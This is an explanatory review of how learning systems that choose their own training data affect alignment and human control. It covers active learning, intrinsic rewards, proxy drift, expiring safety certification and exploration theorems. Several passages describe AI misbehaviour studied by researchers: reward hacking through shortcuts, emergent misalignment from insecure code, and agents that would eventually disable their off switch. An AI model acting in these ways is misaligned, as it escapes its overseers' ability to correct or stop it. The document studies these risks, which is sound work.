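# Alignment and controllability in learning systems that choose their own training inputs

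## What it means for a system to choose its own training inputs

A machine learning system learns by adjusting its parameters in response to data, which people usually choose. A self-directed learner chooses or generates at least some of that data itself. It may request the correct label for one image rather than another, move a camera to see something unfamiliar, set itself a goal to practise, or write text and then learn from it. Anything the learner updates on counts as a training input, including observations, tasks, goals, environments and its own output.

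*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) surveys more than twenty years of work on systems that choose their own training inputs. This choice matters for safety because training inputs largely determine what a system can do and tends to do, so whoever selects them has one of the main means of controlling it.

### Two training processes

A chatbot shows how AI systems are usually trained. A team collects and filters a very large body of text. Engineers then choose a loss, a number that measures the model's error and that training reduces. For a chatbot, this is the error in predicting the next piece of text. They also schedule a long phase of prediction followed by a separate phase of reinforcement learning, in which human judgements of the model's answers supply a reward. The team tests the result, adjusts the training process and finally releases a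 model whose parameters no longer change. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare this to an assembly line and argue that learning has been "outsourced" to human experts. If the world changes, the experts have to train the model again.

A system that chooses its own training inputs learns in a loop. It starts with a rough model of its task or surroundings and estimates where that model is weak. It then selects or produces an input that should help, observes the outcome and updates itself. Each update changes the next choice. People still write the learning algorithm and the rule for judging which inputs are worth having, so this process differs in degree from training on inputs that people choose, and most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

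Lopes and Montesano point out that most learning theory assumes training data come at random from the same distribution as the data the system will meet later. Even in the mildest cases, a learner that picks its next data point breaks this assumption, so many standard performance guarantees no longer apply directly.

### What people can hand over

The least control people can give a system over its training inputs is the choice of which examples to query. In classical active learning, the algorithm chooses the inputs and an outside source provides the correct answers. (Lopes and Montesano use the term for any agent that goes looking for data.) One example is FLARE, a program for simulating materials. It moves simulated atoms in small steps, using a fast learned model of the forces between them, and computes the model's uncertainty along the way. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the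 program pauses the simulation, runs a slow quantum-mechanical calculation for that arrangement of atoms, adds the result to the training data, updates the model and resumes. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin report in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) that methods of this type sometimes need fewer than 100 such calculations for simple materials and small molecules. People keep nearly all the control, because they choose the material and the threshold, and the learner cannot influence the answers it gets. Even so, Chepkasov and colleagues warn that the selected data are a biased sample of the conditions in which scientists will use the model, and that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most.

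Letting the learner choose its training examples does not always help. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four query strategies for training detectors of hate speech on TikTok, and none reliably did better than picking examples at random.

A learner that can move has to decide where to explore. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) describes DySCOVER, a system that controls a simulated robot arm in front of a fixed camera, with no task to perform. One network compresses each camera image and reconstructs it, another predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the arm's movement, and a third chooses the movements. The third network earns reward when the other two make errors, so it steers the arm towards sights and motions that they handle badly. After 10 million simulation steps, the first network's reconstruction error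 on 3,000 separately generated images was about 32% lower than with random movement and 14.5% lower than with a reward for unfamiliar images alone. The researchers still decided what was in the scene and how to weigh the two kinds of error.

Letting a system choose its own goals is a larger concession. In ordinary reinforcement learning with many goals, engineers define the goals in advance, along with a test for whether each has been reached. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. MAGELLAN, a method for agents based on language models, illustrates one part of this, choosing which goal to practise next. The agent learns to predict how competent it is at each goal and how quickly that competence is rising,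 and it favours goals on which it expects to improve. It also uses similarities in meaning between goals, so practice on one informs its estimates for others. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the methods compared, only this one enabled the agent to master all of a large and changing set of goals.

A learner can also generate its own training material instead of relying on experience from the outside world. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system, first learns a model of its environment and then trains its behaviour on sequences of events generated by that model. It needs much less real interaction as a result, but mistakes in the model can become mistakes in the training data. Other algorithms generate tasks at the edge of the learner's current ability, and language models can write exercises or documents for their own further training. The amount of generated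 material is a poor measure of how much choice people have handed over to the system. A model that writes a million practice problems to a fixed human recipe may have less control over its learning than one that writes a hundred and chooses their topics. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction between planning that the agent does itself and planning that a human-written procedure imposes.

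Finally, a system may decide when to switch learning mode, for example when to take in new material and when to stop and consolidate. Examples are scarce. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes an addition to a language model that learns from one domain of text after another. The addition predicts the network's next internal state, makes larger or smaller updates depending on how wrong that prediction was, and freezes part of the state once learning has settled. No person tells it where one domain ends and the next begins. In a small model of about 398 million parameters, it removed 81% of the forgetting that remained without it. Ganguli has withheld the details of the mechanism, so other researchers cannot rebuild it from the paper. Switching how a system learns is also easy to confuse with switching how it acts, which is more common. For example, the agent in *When to Plan* (2026) learns to move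 between quick reactions and slower planning according to its uncertainty, but this does not necessarily change how it learns.

A system can make one of these choices without making the others. A robot might choose where to look while people set all its goals, and a language model might write its own exercises while engineers decide when training starts and ends.

### Intrinsic rewards

A learner that selects its own inputs needs a way to rank them. In the simplest cases, it can rank them by uncertainty alone. Agents that act usually rely on an intrinsic reward, a score that the learner computes without any person judging the result. Colas and colleagues divide these rewards into knowledge-based and competence-based. A learner gets knowledge-based rewards for novelty, such as reaching a rarely visited state, or for prediction error, the difference between what its model predicted and what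 happened. It gets competence-based rewards for achieving goals it has set itself.

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw. A television showing static is never predictable, so an agent with this reward can watch it forever and learn nothing. One remedy is to reward the improvement:

*r* = *e*(before) − *e*(after)

Here *r* is the reward, and *e*(before) and *e*(after) are the model's errors on an event before and after it learns from that event. Suppose the error is 10 both for the static and for a drawer the agent has never opened. A reward for raw error would be 10 in each case. If one round of learning lowers the error for the drawer to 6 and leaves the error for the static at 10, the formula gives a reward of 4 for the drawer and 0 for the static. When the reward is based on competence, it is the rise in the agent's success rate, so the agent gets no reward for goals it has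 already mastered or cannot yet make progress on.

In practice, a single before-and-after comparison is noisy. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) therefore trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the model learns, and subtracts that estimate from the current error. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events, its agent learned a more accurate model in less time than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rare states. In DySCOVER, large arm movements changed the image more and so produced larger prediction errors. The raw reward therefore favoured big movements whether or not the system learned anything from them. Zarifis and colleagues adjusted the reward to count only error above the level expected in that situation.

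Both repairs address the same weakness, which is that an intrinsic reward is a proxy. The learner pursues it in place of the real goal, useful learning, because the two usually go together. The formula does not include what the people in charge want the system to do with what it learns.

### Systems A, B and M

Each of the methods above automates one decision. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture, modelled on how children and animals learn, that would combine such decisions in a single learner.

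System A learns by observing. It builds a predictive model of what it sees and hears, as infants do when they pick up the sounds of their native language before they can speak it. Present-day systems, such as language models in their prediction phase, also learn this way. System A handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what data to get next, and it is hard to tell causes from correlations by observation alone. System B learns by trial and error in pursuit of a goal, as a child learns to walk. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts and well-specified rewards. System A can help System B by providing compact descriptions of the world, predictions of what an action will do, and prediction errors that can serve as intrinsic rewards. System B can help System A by moving the eyes or the body to get more informative data.

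System M is the meta-controller, which selects what the learner attends to and which learning mode it uses. It processes a small number of internal signals, not images or motor commands, and responds by opening and closing the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. Some of the signals concern knowledge, such as uncertainty, prediction error or novelty. Others come from the body, such as a low energy level, or from built-in detectors for important things in the surroundings, such as a face or a looming object. System M can then select an input, turn learning on or off in either system, supply a target or an internal reward, or replay memories.

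A household robot built on this design could learn to open an unfamiliar latch without an engineer assembling a dataset about latches. High prediction error would lead System M to direct attention to the latch and have System B try it. If the attempts kept failing, System M would switch to observation, and System A would watch a person open the door. Later, with the motors disconnected, the robot would replay the stored episodes and learn from them again.

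An outer loop of simulated evolution would set System M's rules beforehand, and they would stay fixed during the learner's lifetime, so people could inspect rules that don't change. But the robot's choices would still drift, because System M's input signals come from two systems that keep changing.

Nobody has built the complete architecture. Dupoux and colleagues call it "a conceptual sketch requiring substantial future work to fully instantiate", and in March 2026 they thought fully autonomous learners of broad scope were probably decades away. Some later work claims to implement parts of it. Ganguli presents the TFGN addition as a working version of Systems A and M in a language model, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a monitoring component in Operon, a software framework for agents, as a concrete System M.

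### Why people want such systems

The most obvious reason for a system to keep learning after deployment is that the world changes. Rare cases that are missing from even a very large training set will keep coming up, and a model with frozen parameters cannot learn from them. A household robot would have to learn each home, and relearn it when somebody moves the furniture.

Developers also worry about running short of good human-written text, and a system that learns only from such text may have difficulty going beyond what people know. A system that acts in the world or generates new problems might get around both limits.

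Human work also takes money and time. In the hate-speech study, human labels for the full training set cost $316, while a language model produced 25,000 labels for $29. One detector scored higher with the language model's labels (0.771 against 0.726 on a standard accuracy measure), but another did better with the human ones. Training a robot often takes up someone's time. A robot that practises closing a door needs somebody to open it again after every attempt, unless it learns to do that too. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes. They suggest that one intervention every few hours or days would be practical. When they made interventions that rare in simulation, existing algorithms performed poorly and often got stuck.

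### Autonomy, controllability and alignment

Sharma and colleagues measure autonomy by how rarely people intervene. A broader definition is more useful for self-directed learners. In this sense, autonomy is how much people let the system choose its own training inputs, goals and learning mode. A robot that runs for a week without help on a fixed list of exercises has little autonomy by this definition.

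Controllability is how far people can predict, direct, correct or stop what a system learns and does. A system is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A system can have either property without the other. A cleaning robot that hides rubbish under the carpet is misaligned, but its owner may still be able to switch it off and retrain it. Another robot may clean exactly as its owner wishes but learn in ways that nobody could predict or correct if its behaviour changed. Dupoux and colleagues expect a tension between adaptability and controllability.

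Researchers have explored three main ways to keep control while leaving the learner some choice. With fitness rewards, an outer loop scores each learner over its whole lifetime and favours the designs that score well, so people shape the kind of learner that results without picking its individual lessons. With constrained environments, designers limit what the training world contains and which actions are possible, and the learner chooses freely within those limits. With interactive oversight, people instruct, correct, approve or interrupt the system while it learns.

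## The conceptual argument that self-chosen inputs weaken human control

Dupoux and colleagues put the concern in a single sentence: as a system gets more autonomy in how it explores, it becomes harder to guarantee that it stays aligned with what people intended. They do not defend the claim at length. Most of the steps behind it come from other researchers, many of whom work on open-ended learning, in which a system has no fixed final task and keeps finding new things to learn. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

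1. People shape a system largely through its training inputs.
2. A self-directed learner takes over part of the choice of those inputs.
3. The learner chooses by a proxy for what people want.
4. What the learner takes in changes what it will choose next.
5. Therefore a check made at one time is weaker evidence of how the system will behave later.

The conclusion is that a check on a self-directed learner still provides evidence, but the evidence goes out of date sooner than it would if people chose all the inputs.

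### Support for the premises

A controlled experiment supports premise 1, the influence of training inputs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on nearly identical text. About 1% of one model's text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. For another model, about 1% showed AI systems behaving badly. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On the scenarios that the documents covered, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time and the model trained on bad examples did so 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model with no added documents.

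Whoever picks that 1% of the data has some power over the result, but the same share had a large effect in one direction and a small one in the other. The bad examples made no difference on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but how much of the choice of training inputs passes to the learner is an open question. In the architecture that Dupoux and colleagues propose, nearly all of it would, because people would design only the environments and the fitness reward.

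Systems that generate their own exercises provide support for Premise 3, that the learner chooses by a proxy. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), a paper on language models that write tasks for other models to solve, warns that a task-writer rewarded for difficulty often produces ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and adds a quality filter for this reason. Random noise can also make a proxy diverge from the real goal. In one set of eight runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a self-improving system kept each proposed change that raised its score on just 16 test items. Its score on those items rose by 12.5 points, but its score on a separate set of 600 items fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

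Premise 4 concerns the feedback from past choices to future ones. The term for this, auto-induced distributional shift, comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) and means a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. If engineers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its own data.

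*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a proxy and this kind of feedback worked together. One language model, the proposer, reads a document and writes a question and its answer. A second model, the solver, trains on those answers. The proposer earns reward for questions on which some, but not all, of the solver's attempts match its answer, so the system relies on agreement as a proxy for correctness. After training, a separate model checked the answers against the documents. In the first round, proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer in 0.3–0.4% of comparisons. By the third round, this had risen to 6.1% for a smaller model and 8.8% for a larger one. Overall agreement, which counted as progress in the system, also rose.

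### A worked example of reweighting

Suppose that 1% of the inputs available to a learner reward a shortcut. They might be programming exercises whose tests a program can pass without doing what the exercise asks. A learner that samples at random meets them 1% of the time. Now suppose the learner prefers exercises on which its success rate is rising fast, and that this makes it weight the flawed ones 20 times as heavily as the rest. Their share of its training becomes:

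(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.20 / 1.19 ≈ 17%

The next round depends on where the new inputs come from. If the learner returns to the original pool with the same preferences, the share is 17% again, however many rounds it runs. If it generates new exercises resembling those it has just trained on, the new pool already contains 17% flawed ones, and the same weighting gives:

(0.168 × 20) / (0.168 × 20 + 0.832 × 1) = 3.36 / 4.19 ≈ 80%

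A third round brings the share to 99%. The learner's preference for the shortcut is no stronger than it was at the start.

| Source of inputs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the original pool | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weighted sampling from the original pool | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Weighted sampling from the learner's own last round | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| Half random from the original pool, half weighted from the last round | 9% | 34% | 46% |

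The runaway growth therefore comes from premise 4. A biased preference alone produces a fixed distortion, which a single check could measure. When each round's choices also determine the next round's options, a check after round 1 would show 17%, with little indication that the figure would later reach 99%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this process mathematically. They considered a model that produces many candidates, keeps those that score well and retrains on them. In the limit of very many candidates, each round follows the rule:

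*p*(next round, *x*) = *p*(this round, *x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / average of *e*^*r*

Here *p* is the probability that the model produces an output *x*, *r*(*x*) is the score that guides the selection, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example, *e*^*r* is 20 for shortcuts and 1 for everything else. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained only on its own selected output converges on the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches the same limit when people's preferences do not vary, and finds that the expected value of *e*^*r* increases with each round of retraining.

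They also ran the process on an image generator that had learned ten kinds of picture, including aeroplanes. When they selected images by how strongly a classifier recognised an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing little else. When they selected by the classifier's confidence, whatever the picture showed, the proportions of the ten kinds still became more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others.

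Keeping some original data in the mix limits the drift. In the last row of the table, the share of flawed exercises levels off at about 48%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a more general bound on how far the model can move from its starting distribution. If the selection picks one of four candidates each time, the bound holds as long as selected output makes up less than a quarter of the training data. In their image experiment, training on two-thirds real images kept the ten kinds of image roughly balanced. People can weaken premise 4 by choosing some of the training data themselves, though this gives the learner less freedom.

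These calculations describe only the learner's exposure to data, and behaviour does not change in fixed proportion to exposure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that fine-tuned models became sharply less accurate and less safe once 10–25% of their data was incorrect, so a rise from 1% to 17% could cross that threshold. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, 1% was enough to produce a large effect.

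### Three levels of incentives

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces how human intent gets lost across three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want, including that the system do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures they program. The *agent incentives* are what the agent in effect pursues after learning.

A specification problem is a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its own bag so it can collect the same dirt forever. In conventional training the incentives are often close to the objective, since someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. The designer of an open-ended system usually has to guess which incentives will eventually lead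 to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues call this indirectness, and compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. For example, an engineer who rewards a household robot for improving its predictions is guessing that curiosity will lead to useful skills.

The agent incentives can then differ from the explicit ones. An agent picks up tendencies that earned reward during training, and these may stop making sense when its surroundings change, just as human appetites evolved for conditions that have since changed. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a robustness problem. Suppose the household robot trained in rooms where every cupboard held unfamiliar objects. It may have learned a general tendency to open things, and would then keep opening them in a home where the cupboards contain medicines.

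Researchers may also be unable to work out what an agent is pursuing, or whether it is indifferent to being switched off. This assurance problem affects premise 5 most directly, because a check can only cover what the people doing it can detect.

Ecoffet and colleagues considered any open-ended search that produces agents. When an agent also chooses its own training data, its incentives affect that data. A robot that tends to open things will gather more experience of opening things, and its next update will build on that experience. If people chose the data, this tendency would not change the next batch.

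They suggest that designers may sometimes want agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, so they do not regard every gap as a fault. They also offer few confident recommendations, because nobody yet knew whether designers could reconcile creativity with control.

### Certification that expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, express premise 5 formally. They imagine a system that produces an endless series of outputs, such as designs, programs or behaviours, and an observer who watches and tries to predict them. Write *L*(*t*, *u*) for the observer's expected error in predicting the output at time *u* after watching up to time *t*. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

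- Novelty: for any times *t* < *u*, there is a later time *v* at which *L*(*t*, *v*) > *L*(*t*, *u*).
- Learnability: for all times *t* < *u* < *v*, *L*(*u*, *v*) < *L*(*t*, *v*).

Novelty means that an observer who stops watching will always find some later output harder to predict than an earlier one. Learnability means that watching for longer makes later outputs easier to predict. For instance, an observer who has seen 100 outputs might expect an error of 3 on output 200 and 5 on output 500. After the observer has watched up to output 200, the expected error on output 500 might fall from 5 to 4. Television static is not learnable, because watching more of it does not make later output easier to predict.

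Sheth and colleagues then define *R*(*t*, *u*) as the harm that the observer, at time *t*, expects from the output at time *u*. An output is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold *ε*. Certification fails when, for some *t* < *u* < *v*:

*R*(*t*, *u*) ≤ *ε* and *R*(*t*, *v*) > *ε*

The output at time *u* passes and the output at time *v* does not. The alignment condition has the same form, but uses a measure of distance from human values instead of harm.

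These formulas define a failure without showing that it will happen. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires some notion of alignment with human values. Even with that notion, novelty need not lead to harm. A program that keeps inventing chess problems could surprise its observer forever without hurting anyone. Premise 3 above links novelty to harm, because if the learner follows a proxy, its novel outputs may move in a direction that people did not choose.

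The definition also leaves out the most worrying case, in which both outputs look safe at time *t* but the later one turns out to be harmful. Both risks in the formula are estimates made at time *t*, so an observer who could calculate them would know in advance that the certificate was going to expire. Describing the omitted case would require comparing the estimate with the actual harm. Learnability gives some reason for hope, since an observer who keeps watching predicts better and can renew the certificate, but the observer has to do so faster than the system changes.

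Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, try to prove a stronger conclusion for groups of AI agents that learn only from one another's output. If nothing from outside enters the loop, each version of the system depends on human values only through the version before it. A standard theorem of information theory then implies:

*I*(human values; system after round *t* + 1) ≤ *I*(human values; system after round *t*)

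Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The system's information about human values cannot increase, but it could stay the same, and the system could get better at acting on the information it already has.

Wang and colleagues add assumptions to move from "cannot increase" to "tends to decay". A finite sample may miss rare behaviours. For example, a safe response that the system gives once in 10,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. They assume that the next update makes absent behaviours, and everything similar to them, less likely. This assumption is plausible for some systems, but they do not derive it from the isolation of the loop.

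Most self-directed learners take in data from their surroundings. A robot exploring a kitchen, for example, collects new data all day, but little of it shows what its owner wants.

### Objections and the evidence that would settle them

Training data chosen by people can also misalign a system. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on mixtures of helpful conversation and code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the answers had to be formatted as code, which resembled the training examples, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and the one trained on 90% did so 25.0% of the time. Neither model was still learning, so a check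 can miss later behaviour even when a system does not choose its own training data.

This objection accepts premise 1 and adds to the evidence for it, but disputes the significance of premise 2. If choosing the inputs gave people little control, they lose little by handing over the choice. One reply is that people who choose a dataset can at least inspect it, remove the suspect part and train again, whereas removing one early input from a self-directed learner's training could change everything it chose afterwards. To settle this, researchers would have to start from identical models and the same pool of data, let people select the inputs for one model and let the other select its own, and then test both repeatedly, including with cues from their training. Chen and colleagues made this sort of comparison for accuracy, but not for alignment. Their smaller model scored 40.0% on a set of search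 questions after training on its own curriculum, and 40.1% with a method that uses questions and answers supplied from outside.

Drift might also matter less if it is easy to correct later, even with an outdated check. All four premises would still hold, but the conclusion would have less practical weight. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, however, found misaligned answers to code-like prompts even after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The smaller repair may have worked only for the questions the researchers asked. Tests with cues from the original training data would show whether this is the case.

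Another objection is that a learner might choose inputs that correct its errors. It would still choose by a proxy, but the proxy would lead it back towards what people want. This objection denies the harmful divergence that premise 3 implies and makes the feedback in premise 4 an advantage. The idea has some theoretical support. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) models a learner deciding between two hypotheses and finds that choosing its evidence well can reduce its probability of error exponentially, compared with having a single source and no choice. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) offers more qualified support, showing that when learners' models are too simple to represent the truth, the samples they choose can either offset or amplify the resulting errors.

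Language models do not reliably look for evidence that they are wrong unless someone prompts them to. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on a game from human psychology. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes new triples to see whether they also fit. All eleven proposed more triples that agreed with their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Among the six that reasoned at length before answering, instructions to consider alternatives or opposites raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Models can therefore choose better tests, although in this study the instructions to do so came from people.

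A learner also needs a source of correction that does not share its mistakes. Chen and colleagues divided their documents into two groups and had questions from each group scored by a solver trained only on the other. Agreement on wrong answers fell from 6.1% to 3.0% in the smaller model and from 8.8% to 3.7% in the larger one. Using a separate solver trained on the same documents barely helped. In programming, *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification. The model improved on problems it had set itself without finding ways to exploit the reward. This nearly removes premise 3 for correctness, but no verifier can establish that the specification is what people wanted.

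Researchers could test this objection by giving learners two known flaws, a false belief about the world and a mistaken idea of what people want. They would then count how often each learner selects inputs that would correct each flaw, compare this with random sampling, and track whether the difference grows or shrinks from round to round. If learners sought out corrections to both flaws, premise 3 would be much weaker. If they corrected only the false belief, they would become more capable while staying just as misaligned.

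## Mathematical results on exploration and on deferring to people

A learner that gathers its own training inputs by acting can do lasting damage before it has learned what is dangerous. Several groups have proved theorems about this risk. The theorems hold for any learner that meets their assumptions, however capable, so their practical importance depends on how many real learners meet those assumptions.

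In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore enough to be certain of eventually acting as well as possible, whatever world they are in. They proved, roughly, that any such agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated.

### The exploration theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a way of behaving is the future reward the agent can expect from it, with sooner rewards counting for more, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. The world can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds whose laws change without warning.

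An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, with probability 1:

*V*\*(*t*) − *V*(*t*) → 0 as *t* grows

Here *V*(*t*) is the value of the agent's own behaviour from time *t* onwards, and *V*\*(*t*) is the value of the best possible behaviour from the same position. This standard is lenient because it measures the agent only against what is still possible from its current position. A robot that has fallen down a staircase and broken meets the standard if nothing it could still do would have a higher value.

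Most theory of reinforcement learning rules out such accidents by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Video games that restart after each defeat satisfy this assumption, and robot experiments use frequent resets for the same purpose. Cohen and colleagues drop ergodicity and instead assume "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the agent's actual world leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a course could safely stop exploring.

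Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible if and only if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability *ε*.

If the event is the agent's own destruction and it never happens, the agent must have lost every lasting opportunity to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means. It also does not suit a household robot whose designers have blocked off the stairs, so the theorem allows for safety through a constrained environment.

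The theorem also covers events other than destruction, such as the agent disabling its own off switch, as long as the event shows up in the record of the agent's actions and observations. Unless something puts the switch out of the agent's reach, the theorem implies that the agent will eventually disable it, which could be worse for the people in charge than losing the robot.

### Why the agent has to try everything

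The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out that something it has given up on will work next time.

Suppose a robot is asymptotically optimal in every computable world. It has driven off the top step three times and survived, and it never does so again, although it often passes the stairs. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly, except that a fourth drive off the step brings maximal reward for ever. A computer could simulate this world, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there too. Each time the robot reaches the stairs in the second world, the best available value is 1. But because it never makes the fourth attempt, it collects the same rewards as in the real world, where No Heaven holds, so its own value stays clearly below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the robot is asymptotically optimal in every computable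 world.

The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts and to any course of action a computer program could specify. The agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these actions destroys the agent with probability at least *ε* per attempt, the agent's chance of surviving *N* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows.

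Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average. They also point out that every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far tries everything in this way, even in worlds where a heaven exists.

The result depends on the risk per attempt staying above some fixed level. The table compares a constant risk of 1% with a risk of 1%/*k*² on attempt *k*, which falls from 1% to 0.25%, then 0.11%, and so on.

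| Attempts | Survival at a constant 1% risk | Survival at a risk of 1%/*k*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 98.4% |

In the middle column, the chance of survival after 500 attempts is 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007. In the last column, the risks add up to only 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.0164, however long the agent continues. An agent can therefore survive exploring for ever if the danger falls quickly enough. With a risk of 1%/*k*, the chance of survival tends to zero, but it is still about 87% after a million attempts. The theorem puts no limit on how long this decline can take.

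Most learners reduce their risk by working out which attempts are dangerous and skipping them. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot skip any, so its risk would fall only if the attempts themselves became less dangerous.

### Learners with prior knowledge

Hardly any practical learner tries to be optimal in every computable world. A robot built for a kitchen or warehouse can start with the knowledge that gravity will work tomorrow as it does today, so it has no reason to keep testing the stairs. Curiosity-driven robots of the kind described earlier are also not guaranteed to become optimal eventually, so the theorem does not imply that they will destroy themselves. Those rewarded for learning progress stop pursuing an activity once they stop improving at it.

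Cohen and colleagues give an example of a rational learner that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The learner initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming and 25% to its having already come. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the risky action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for the safe action. If the learner tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the date will never come rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again. If the date was step 101, the learner never gets the higher reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues still regard its behaviour as reasonable.

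This escape makes safety depend on the learner's beliefs. A robot may be unsure whether a cupboard contains anything useful but confident that opening it will do no lasting harm. If that confidence is justified, exploring the cupboard is sensible. A self-directed learner bases much of that confidence on inputs it chose itself, so it can mistake a gap in its experience for evidence of safety.

### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

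Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that does no exploring of its own. It assigns probabilities to the worlds it might be in and to the ways its mentor, who could be a person or another trusted system, might behave. At each step Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose, and it learns from the result.

The probability *β* of handing over a step depends on *expected information gain*, a measure of how far Mentee expects its beliefs to shift if it watches the mentor for a while:

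*β* = sum over *m* ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ *k* < *m* of [1 / (*m*²(*m* + 1))] × min{1, (*η*/*m*) × *V*(*m*, *k*)}

*V*(*m*, *k*) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps of mentoring, and *η* is a constant that the designer sets. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so *β* is a proper probability. If *η* is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 4 bits of information from a single step of mentoring, that term adds 1/2 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points, to the chance of handing over. Terms for longer spells add to this. The rule includes expectations from earlier steps so that once a long spell of mentoring looks worthwhile, the chance of handing over stays up long enough to complete it.

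Mentee has two guarantees, both with probability 1:

- *β* → 0, so it asks for less and less help.
- In the long run, the value of its behaviour is at least that of the mentor's.

Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each useful period of mentoring removes some of it. The chance of handing control to the mentor therefore cannot stay above a fixed level, because Mentee would then gain infinite information. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's behaviour would earn, and it would detect if its own behaviour were earning less.

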